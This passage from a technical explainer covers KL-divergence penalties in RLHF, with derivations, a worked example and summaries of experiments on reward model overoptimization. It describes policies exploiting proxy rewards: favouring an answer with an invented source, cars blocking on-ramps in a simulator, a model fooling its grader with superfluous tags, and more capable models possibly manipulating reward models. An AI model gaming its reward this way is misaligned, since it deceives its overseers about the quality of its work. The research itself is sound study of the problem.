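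Ridge does better on that average, but early stopping does better on some problems. Ali and colleagues also derive the exact quadratic penalty that gives the same answer as gradient ascent stopped at time t. In a direction with curvature h, the penalty's strength is h/(e^(ht) − 1), which is close to 1/t in flat directions and almost zero in steep ones. In the worked example, 21 steps of size 0.05 give filter factors of 1.00 in the steep direction and 0.10 in the flat one. With slope errors of 0.3 of either sign, the expected loss is 0.0495, compared with 0.0615 for the best ridge penalty. Early stopping does better here because the two curvatures are far apart and all the doubtful movement is in the flatter direction.

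The number of steps is as hard to choose as λ, and taking too many removes the protection. With a slope error of +0.3, a thousand steps of size 0.05 bring the flat coordinate to 3.97. The correspondence with ridge also depends on the optimizer. An exactly equivalent penalty exists after every number of steps only if the step size is below the inverse of the largest curvature, which is 0.1 here. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature before each step, so a partial Newton step covers the same fraction of the distance in every direction, and stopping early shortens reliable moves as much as unreliable ones.

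## Penalizing divergence from a reference policy in RLHF

In the examples so far, the decision-maker chose a list of quantities. A company that trains a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead chooses a probability for each response the model could give, so the remedy has to limit how far these probabilities move.

### From human ratings to a penalized objective

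A policy π assigns a probability π(y) to each possible response y to a prompt. The formulas below are for one prompt, and developers average them over many. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of responses and fit a reward model, which scores each response, so that differences in score predict the raters' preferences. In the standard version, a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one five points higher wins 99%.

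This score is the proxy reward r(y). It differs from the true reward u(y), the quality it is meant to measure, by an error e(y) = r(y) − u(y). Raters compare only a tiny share of the responses a model could give, so the reward model must extrapolate to the rest. A policy trained only to raise the proxy reward may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π0, usually the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. They maximize

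Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π0), where KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. If π drops responses that made up half of the reference's probability and doubles the probability of the others, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty strength β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence.

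### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes four steps.

1. Let Z = Σ π0(y)exp(r(y)/β), and define the policy π_r(y) = π0(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z.
3. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r), for any policy π.
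4. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the only optimum, and its value is β log Z.

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled. For a fixed β, the odds between two responses therefore change by a factor that depends only on the difference between their scores. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two responses with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, which is convenient because pairwise comparisons provide information only about differences in score.

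Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, use another property of the optimal policy π_r. The score minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(π_r(y)/π0(y)), is the same for every response. A high-scoring response becomes more probable until its larger penalty offsets its higher score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the formula in step 2 to write the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the raters' comparisons (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). DPO still uses the reference policy and β.

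### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give a vague answer to a question, a good answer, or an answer with an invented source, which the reward model mistakes for an excellent one. Their probabilities under the reference policy are 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5.

| β | Vague | Good | Invented source | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
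|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.118 | 0.003 | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.863 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.107 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.767 | −0.359 | 0.492 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 6.908 |

As the penalty weakens, the expected proxy reward rises at every step, but the expected true reward peaks near β = 3.2 and then falls well below its starting value. This overoptimization can't be detected from the proxy reward alone.

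The peak comes from the exponential in the formula. As β falls from 5 to 1, the probability of the good answer rises by a factor of 1.7 and that of the invented source by a factor of 42. When the penalty is strong, both rise by modest factors, and the good answer matters more because it started out a hundred times as common.

We can also find the turning point from a covariance. As 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy. Under the reference policy this covariance is 0.064, so a little optimization helps. The covariance falls to zero at the peak and is negative beyond it, where the invented source dominates. A positive correlation under the reference policy therefore shows only that a small first step will increase the true reward.

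### Where the curvature comes from

The expected reward Σ π(y)r(y) is linear in the probabilities, so its second derivatives are all zero and every direction is flat in the sense used earlier. Without a penalty, the best policy therefore puts all the probability on the response with the highest score. If the two highest scores are almost equal, a tiny error in them can move all the probability from one response to the other.

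The penalty supplies all the curvature. The second derivative of π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)) is 1/π(y), so the curvature matrix of the penalized objective is diagonal with entries β/π(y). Its inverse has entries π(y)/β. A small error in the scores therefore changes the probability of each response by about

π(y)(e(y) − ē)/β,

where ē is the average error under the policy. Doubling β halves the response to a small error.

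A ridge penalty restrains flat directions more than steep ones, but in RLHF no direction is steep. The policy depends on r(y)/β, which equals u(y)/β + e(y)/β, where u is the accurate part of the score and e is the error. The penalty therefore scales down both parts by the same factor.

It does treat common and rare responses differently. For a small change δ(y) in each probability, starting from the reference policy, the terms linear in δ cancel because the changes sum to zero. This leaves

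KL(π‖π0) ≈ ½ Σ δ(y)²/π0(y).

This is a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1/π0(y) on each response. Moving one percentage point of probability from the vague answer to the good one adds 0.00054 nats of divergence, close to the 0.00056 given by the quadratic formula. Moving it to the invented source instead adds 0.0164 nats, 30 times as much.

For the invented source, the quadratic formula gives 0.050 nats, three times the true divergence. The formula overestimates because the move makes that response eleven times as likely, and the divergence rises more slowly than a quadratic over so large a change. Putting all the probability on a response y gives a divergence of −log π0(y), which is 2.3 nats for the good answer and 6.9 for the invented source. If one response is a million times rarer than another under the reference policy, putting all the probability on it gives a divergence only 13.8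 nats larger. The penalty discourages rare responses, but a large enough error in the score can still outweigh it. Only responses with a reference probability of exactly zero are ruled out, because the divergence is then infinite by the convention stated in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### The loss from an error in the reward

Let π_u be the optimal policy for the true reward, with the same β and reference policy. Step 3 of the derivation holds for any reward, so we can apply it to u. The penalized true objective of any policy π is then its best possible value minus β KL(π‖π_u). For the policy π_r, which developers obtain by training on the proxy reward, the loss is therefore exactly

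β KL(π_r‖π_u).

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for decisions made over many steps. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives a version for penalties that replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance.

For small errors the loss has a simpler form.

1. The two policies differ only through the error, so π_r(y) is proportional to π_u(y)exp(e(y)/β).
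2. Their divergence is therefore the average of e/β under π_r, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(e/β) under π_u.
3. If e is small compared with β, the first term is about ē/β + Var(e)/β² and the second about ē/β + Var(e)/(2β²). Here ē and Var(e) are the mean and variance of the error under π_u.
4. The difference is Var(e)/(2β²). Multiplying by β gives a loss of about Var(e)/(2β).

This is the counterpart of ½ε'H⁻¹ε, the loss from a slope error in the quadratic model. The inverse curvature has entries π(y)/β, so the quadratic formula would give ½ Σ π(y)e(y)²/β. Because the probabilities must sum to one, an error common to all responses has no effect. Removing this common error turns the average squared error into a variance.

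Suppose the reward model scores the vague answer and the invented source correctly but overrates the good answer by 0.3. With β = 3, the formula gives a loss of 0.0017, and the exact loss is 0.0018.

The variance formula can greatly underestimate the loss when errors are large. In the original example, the reward model overrates the invented source by 10 points. At β = 3, the formula gives a loss of 0.003, but the exact loss is 0.036. At β = 1, it gives 0.0003, but the exact loss is 1.01. This happens because the formula uses probabilities from π_u, which almost never gives the invented source, whereas the policy trained on the proxy gives it often. Liu proves that if the largest and smallest errors differ by at most β, the loss is at most 0.72 Var(e)/β, with the variance taken under the trained policy.

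The size of the error relative to β also determines how much extra data helps. Random errors in estimated scores shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Without a penalty, the worst-case loss shrinks at the same rate, because a small error can switch the policy between two nearly equal responses. With a penalty, the loss depends on the squared error once the errors are below β, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Liu confirmed this change in simulations of small decision problems, where the errors came from estimating how the environment responds to actions. The faster rate applies only to random errors, because more data does not remove systematic ones.

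### The penalized objective and the true reward

The loss formulas describe the true reward minus the penalty, which can move in the opposite direction from the true reward. When the reward model overrates the good answer by 0.3 at β = 3, the penalized objective falls by 0.0018, but the expected true reward rises from 0.132 to 0.144. The penalty had kept the good answer rarer than it would be under the true reward alone, and the error partly offset this. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that a learning algorithm that does well on the penalized objective may still do poorly on plain reward.

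Any drop in the true reward is also bounded. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest errors, and K the divergence of the trained policy from the reference.

1. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized proxy objective, so its expected proxy reward has risen by at least βK.
2. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the average error can't have risen by more than R√(K/2).
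3. The true reward has therefore changed by at least βK − R√(K/2), which is never below −R²/(8β).

This guarantee has the same form as the one for a ridge penalty. It holds even if training stops short of the optimum, as long as step 1 is true. But it is often too loose to be useful. In the three-response example, R is 10, so at β = 1 the guarantee allows the true reward to fall by 12.5, which is more than the range of true rewards. If the errors have no upper limit, as with heavy-tailed errors, there is no guarantee.

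### Limits on each step and limits on the total distance

Reinforcement-learning algorithms also use KL divergence to keep each policy update small. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) distinguishes methods that penalize divergence from a baseline policy from methods that limit divergence between successive policies. The second group includes trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used in RLHF.

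TRPO sets a maximum divergence between the latest policy and the next one. PPO usually achieves something similar by clipping. A response consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its probability under the latest policy. It also estimates the advantage A, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO then maximizes the average of

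min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end, and ε is here a small constant. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more likely than before. Another version of PPO, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes, replaces clipping with a penalty on the divergence from the latest policy.

These limits keep training stable, because the algorithm estimates its gradients from responses by the latest policy, and the estimates become unreliable if the policy changes too much. They do not limit the total distance the policy moves, because the latest policy itself changes as training proceeds.

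Suppose developers apply a KL penalty of strength 30 only to divergence from the latest policy, and solve each update exactly. Each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/30) and rescales them. After k updates, the policy is the same as with a single penalty of strength 30/k toward the original reference. In the three-response example, ten updates give β = 3 and an expected true reward of 0.107. Thirty updates give β = 1 and lower the expected true reward to −0.36, and further updates bring it toward −5.

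RLHF systems often combine two limits on how far the policy can move. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, describe the standard combination as clipping relative to the latest policy, to keep training stable, and a KL penalty relative to the initial model, to discourage the policy from exploiting reward errors. They argue that the two limits interfere with each other as training proceeds, because the new policy has to stay close to both the initial and the latest one, and the region near both shrinks as those two move apart.

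One proposed penalty, of strength β, gives weight α to the divergence from the initial model and 1 − α to the divergence from the latest policy. Each update then has the same solution as one with an ordinary KL penalty whose reference policy is proportional to π0(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α), where π0 is the initial model and π_t is the latest policy. A language model used as a judge preferred the resulting answers to those of standard PPO in about 59% of comparisons.

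Part of the extra freedom comes from weaker protection. If the reward stays fixed and each update is exact, each update multiplies log(π_t(y)/π0(y)) by 1 − α and then adds r(y)/β, apart from a constant. The log ratio settles at r(y)/(αβ), so the final policy is the same as under a penalty of strength αβ toward the initial model. For example, β = 10 and α = 0.1 give the same final policy as a penalty of strength 1 toward the initial model. A fair comparison with standard PPO should therefore account for how far each policy ends up from the initial model.

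### Computing the penalty token by token

Developers estimate the divergence from samples because a language model has too many possible responses to compute it exactly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so log(π(y)/π0(y)) is a sum with one term per token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes a setup in which the model receives a penalty for divergence at every token and the reward model's score once, at the end of the response. In the formula that He and colleagues give, the penalty is β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the two models.

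Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.75. The penalty is 0.69β for the first token and −0.41β for the second, so choosing the second slightly increases the reward. The policy chooses each token half the time, so the average penalty is 0.144β, which is β times the divergence.

Practitioners call this log-ratio the K1 estimator. A popular alternative, K3, adds π0/π − 1 to it. This term averages zero, so K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative and usually varies less. For the two tokens above, K3 is 0.193 and 0.095, compared with 0.693 and −0.405 for K1.

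*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and the probability of sampling that response. Software that differentiates only the estimate misses the second effect. For K1, this leaves the average gradient of log π(y), which equals the gradient of Σ π(y) and is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The KL term then adds noise to the gradient without penalizing divergence on average, whatever the value of β.

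Differentiating K3 directly pulls the policy toward the reference, but it penalizes the reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π), at each token. That divergence averages over the reference's responses, so it penalizes the policy for neglecting common responses but hardly at all for producing rare ones. If each answer in the three-response example were a single token, the reversed penalty with β = 3 would give the invented source a probability of 0.39. The expected true reward would be −1.86, compared with 0.107 under the intended penalty. The two divergences have the same quadratic approximation near the reference, so the mistake matters most when the policy has moved far from it.

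Adding K3 directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is common. GRPO, a widely used successor to PPO, does this. PPO-style RLHF instead subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm accounts for how each token affects later penalties. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations by training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

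| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its advantage in the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike those in training. In the other model, the averages were 16% and 4%. The reward came from checking answers against the correct ones, so the results do not show which combination protects better against an inaccurate reward model.

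Even putting K1 in the reward gives a biased gradient if the responses come from an older version of the policy. This is common in large training runs, which generate responses and update the model at the same time. Shah and colleagues found that training in this setting remained stable with the same two combinations but not without a penalty.

Some developers omit the penalty, particularly when a program can check the answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that the policy usually stays close to its starting point even without the penalty, because training begins there and rarely runs to convergence. This is a form of early stopping, so the protection weakens if training continues.

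## What experiments with KL penalties have found

In the three-response example, the proxy reward kept rising as the KL penalty weakened, while the true reward rose slightly and then collapsed. Checking whether the same thing happens in real language models requires measuring the true reward at many points during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters.

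### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score along the way.

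The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves like a distance for small changes. The gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas, where a and c are constants fitted to the data:

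- d(a − cd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − c log d) for reinforcement learning

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Their formulas imply that the gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of 10 nats.

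With larger proxy models, c was smaller, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed gold reward, the expected gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly.

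### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty strength for a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

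The KL penalty doesn't improve the trade-off between gold reward and distance from the reference policy. This is less surprising given that penalizing each update's divergence from the latest policy can produce the same policy as a single penalty toward the reference. PPO also limits each update, so stopping it after a certain number of updates could give roughly the same policy as a KL penalty. The penalty would still be useful for deciding where training ends.

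Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), most of which they left at their defaults. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

KL divergence from the original model is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward greatly.

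### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

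As the penalty weakened, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. The usual training statistics did not predict overoptimization. Among models of the same size, accuracy at ranking pairs of responses had no visible relationship to win rate.

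Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an example in which the loss is, in effect, perfectly flat in one direction. Suppose two raters compare the same two responses and disagree, and nobody rates a third response. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to the third and splits the rest equally between the first two. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so there are many such directions.

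The penalty in DPO, whose strength is set by β, is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy, but it often fails to. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. The DPO loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. For small differences, the loss contains a linear term that increases this difference and a squared term that pulls it back toward zero. The squared term would have the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor, if the pairs came from the current policy, but they come from the reference policy. As the two policies move apart, the squared term restrains only responses that the reference policy tends to give, and probability can shift to other responses.

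Nguyen and colleagues' remedy weights each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the reference policy, and limits the weights so they don't become too noisy. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially when β is small. However, the weighting can't supply ratings for responses that are missing from the data.

### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

In tasks with many steps, small changes in behavior can add up. A program that gives a diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step than the original policy would still acts much like that policy, but the patient's glucose may end up far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters over time.

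"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" calls a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy. The paper measures the change in occupancy, the probability of each state and action under a policy, with the chi-squared divergence χ². This is the average of μ/μ0 − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ0 are the occupancies of the new and base policies.

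This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, which we can derive in four steps.

1. Rescale the proxy reward and the true reward so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call them p and t.
2. Write p = ρt + √(1 − ρ²)z. The remainder z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of z under the new policy is at most √χ².
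4. Averaging step 2 under the new policy and rearranging shows that the average of t is at least the average of p minus √((1 − ρ²)χ²), all divided by ρ.

The objective derived from the bound is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.56 and σ is 0.34, so λ is 0.28. The policy that maximizes this objective gives the good answer 94% of the time and the invented source 6%. The bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.34, and the actual rise is 0.56, from 0.09 to 0.65. With the best KL penalty, the true reward reaches only 0.107. The invented source is 58 times as common under the chi-squared policy as under the base policy, and the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to that ratio, whereas the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm.

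This example favors the chi-squared penalty because the badly misjudged response is so rare under the reference. In general, the bound doesn't guarantee that any policy can improve on the base policy, and nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three simulators and on a language model. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The pandemic simulator's proxy left out the political consequences of lockdowns, and the glucose simulator's proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

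The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
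| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the glucose simulator, the KL penalty on actions didn't improve on the base policy, while the same penalty on occupancy achieved most of the possible gain. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the states alone gave the best result, −10.24, but achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

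For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, the chi-squared penalty outperformed the KL penalty by 0.13, but this difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty was 0.27. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions may matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

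### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Training for k stages with a penalty of strength β should be equivalent to training for one stage with strength β/k, so these resets should give no more protection than a weaker penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets give more protection than this equivalence implies.

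They trained four models on the Reddit summarization task, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries to 78.1%, from 62.2% with a carefully tuned ordinary KL penalty. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth lost half a point. To test the theory directly, they compared β = 0.3 with five resets against β = 0.06 without resets. The proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference also helped, though less.

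Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes, which the theory ignores. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and then leveled off. With further training, the policy moved to a region where the proxy reward was less sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. The reward model also ranked the policy's responses more accurately there, so the next stage had a better starting point. The method is slow because much of this improvement comes after the proxy reward has stopped rising.

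The way Ackermann and colleagues computed the penalty may explain part of their result. They put it in the loss, where GRPO's usual K3 estimator penalizes the reversed divergence. Resets keep each move small, which brings this penalty closer to the intended one. In the three-response example, replacing one stage of the reversed penalty at β = 3 with ten stages at β = 30 raises the true reward from −1.86 to 0.103. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the proxy reward also differs greatly between those two cases, whereas Ackermann and colleagues found similar proxy rewards.

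### Favoring flat regions of the reward

If the reward model is accurate in flat regions, developers can aim for those regions directly. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters. To estimate the penalty's effect, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it and compute the gradient again. In one of their math experiments, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

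The experiments tested the method on following instructions and on school math problems. For instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. In the math task shown here, the reward came from a small language model that graded the response with access to the correct answer. The table gives win rates for instructions and accuracy for math, in percent, and the column headings give the size of the trained model in billions of parameters.

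| Method | Instructions, 0.5 | Instructions, 1.5 | Instructions, 3 | Math, 0.5 | Math, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

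Without a penalty, the larger math model ended up far worse than it started. In a similar run, the smaller model had learned to fool the judge by adding superfluous brackets and tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage, and gradient regularization did better. When a program checked the math answers, the smaller model scored 56.2% with gradient regularization, 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with a KL penalty.

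The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Ackermann and colleagues used a single KL strength, 0.05, for math without tuning it. In the instruction task, they repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Resets beat gradient regularization by 42.4% to 40.2% in the run with the most accurate reward model.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that errors do the most damage in flat directions, because the two address different problems. The earlier finding is about how far a given error in the slope moves the optimum. Gradient regularization is for a reward that may have many peaks, where the shape of the peaks helps show which high scores are likely to be errors.

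Suppose the true reward can't change by more than 1 point per unit of distance. If the proxy reward rises by 3 points over half a unit, at least 2.5 points of that rise must be error. A broad, flat peak shows no such sign of error, so it is a safer choice than a spike like this one. However, small errors in slope can still move the optimum a long way within the flat peak, so an anchor is still needed.

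A flat peak can also be wrong. If raters overrate every answer of a certain kind by the same amount, the proxy will be too high for all of them without any sharp change. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then encourage reward hacking, though they didn't see this happen. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, and it is hard to define a distance between two written answers that would make the assumption about the true reward hold.

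### Penalizing distance from two policies

In February 2026, He and colleagues published tests of their dual-KL penalty, which puts weight α on divergence from the initial model and the rest on divergence from the latest policy. On a test of helpfulness, the penalty raised PPO's win rate against the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when they also kept PPO's clipping.

They also developed a simpler algorithm, DAR, that trains the model to imitate its own responses. It gives more weight to responses with high rewards and less to those that have become much more common than they were under the initial model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the best of the other reinforcement-learning methods. Most of the advantage came from summarization, where DAR won 98.3% and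 GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

He et al. also plot reward against KL divergence and find that DAR achieves more reward for less divergence. This comparison is biased toward DAR because they measure its divergence from a mixture of the initial model and the latest policy. That mixture moves with the policy, so the divergence can stay small even when the policy is far from the initial model.

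Varying α was a more informative test. Lowering it improved performance at first, but also made the answers longer. At α = 0, with no penalty toward the initial model, the answers became needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. The theory predicts this kind of failure for an anchor that moves with the policy. A small weight on the fixed anchor prevented it in these runs, but may not be enough in longer ones.

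### Small models and substitutes for the true reward

The experiments consistently show that a policy trained on an imperfect reward without any restraint can end up worse than it started, and that keeping it near a reference policy prevents much of the damage. The evidence for any particular alternative to the KL penalty is much weaker. Chi-squared penalties, gradient regularization and dual-KL penalties each did better in the papers that proposed them, but none of the three papers compares its method with the other two.

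Most of the evidence on language models also relies on a substitute for the true reward. When one reward model stands in for the true reward and another is the proxy, they may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error appears to improve. Gao and colleagues mention this problem and add that their setup leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit their larger reward model too, given enough optimization, so they didn't train a language model directly on it. Rafailov and colleagues and He and colleagues used language models as judges, and these may have similar weaknesses.

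This difficulty doesn't arise with the math problems, because the correct answers are known, or with the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, because a formula defines the true reward. These tests give the clearest evidence that a penalty can prevent large losses. However, the simulators don't involve language models, and the math experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

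The other language models were small too, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the effect of size is unclear. Rafailov and colleagues found less overoptimization in larger models, but Gao and colleagues, who compared only two sizes, found about the same amount in both. They also caution against extrapolating their curves to much more capable models, which might learn to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

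## Choosing the anchor, the distance measure and the strength

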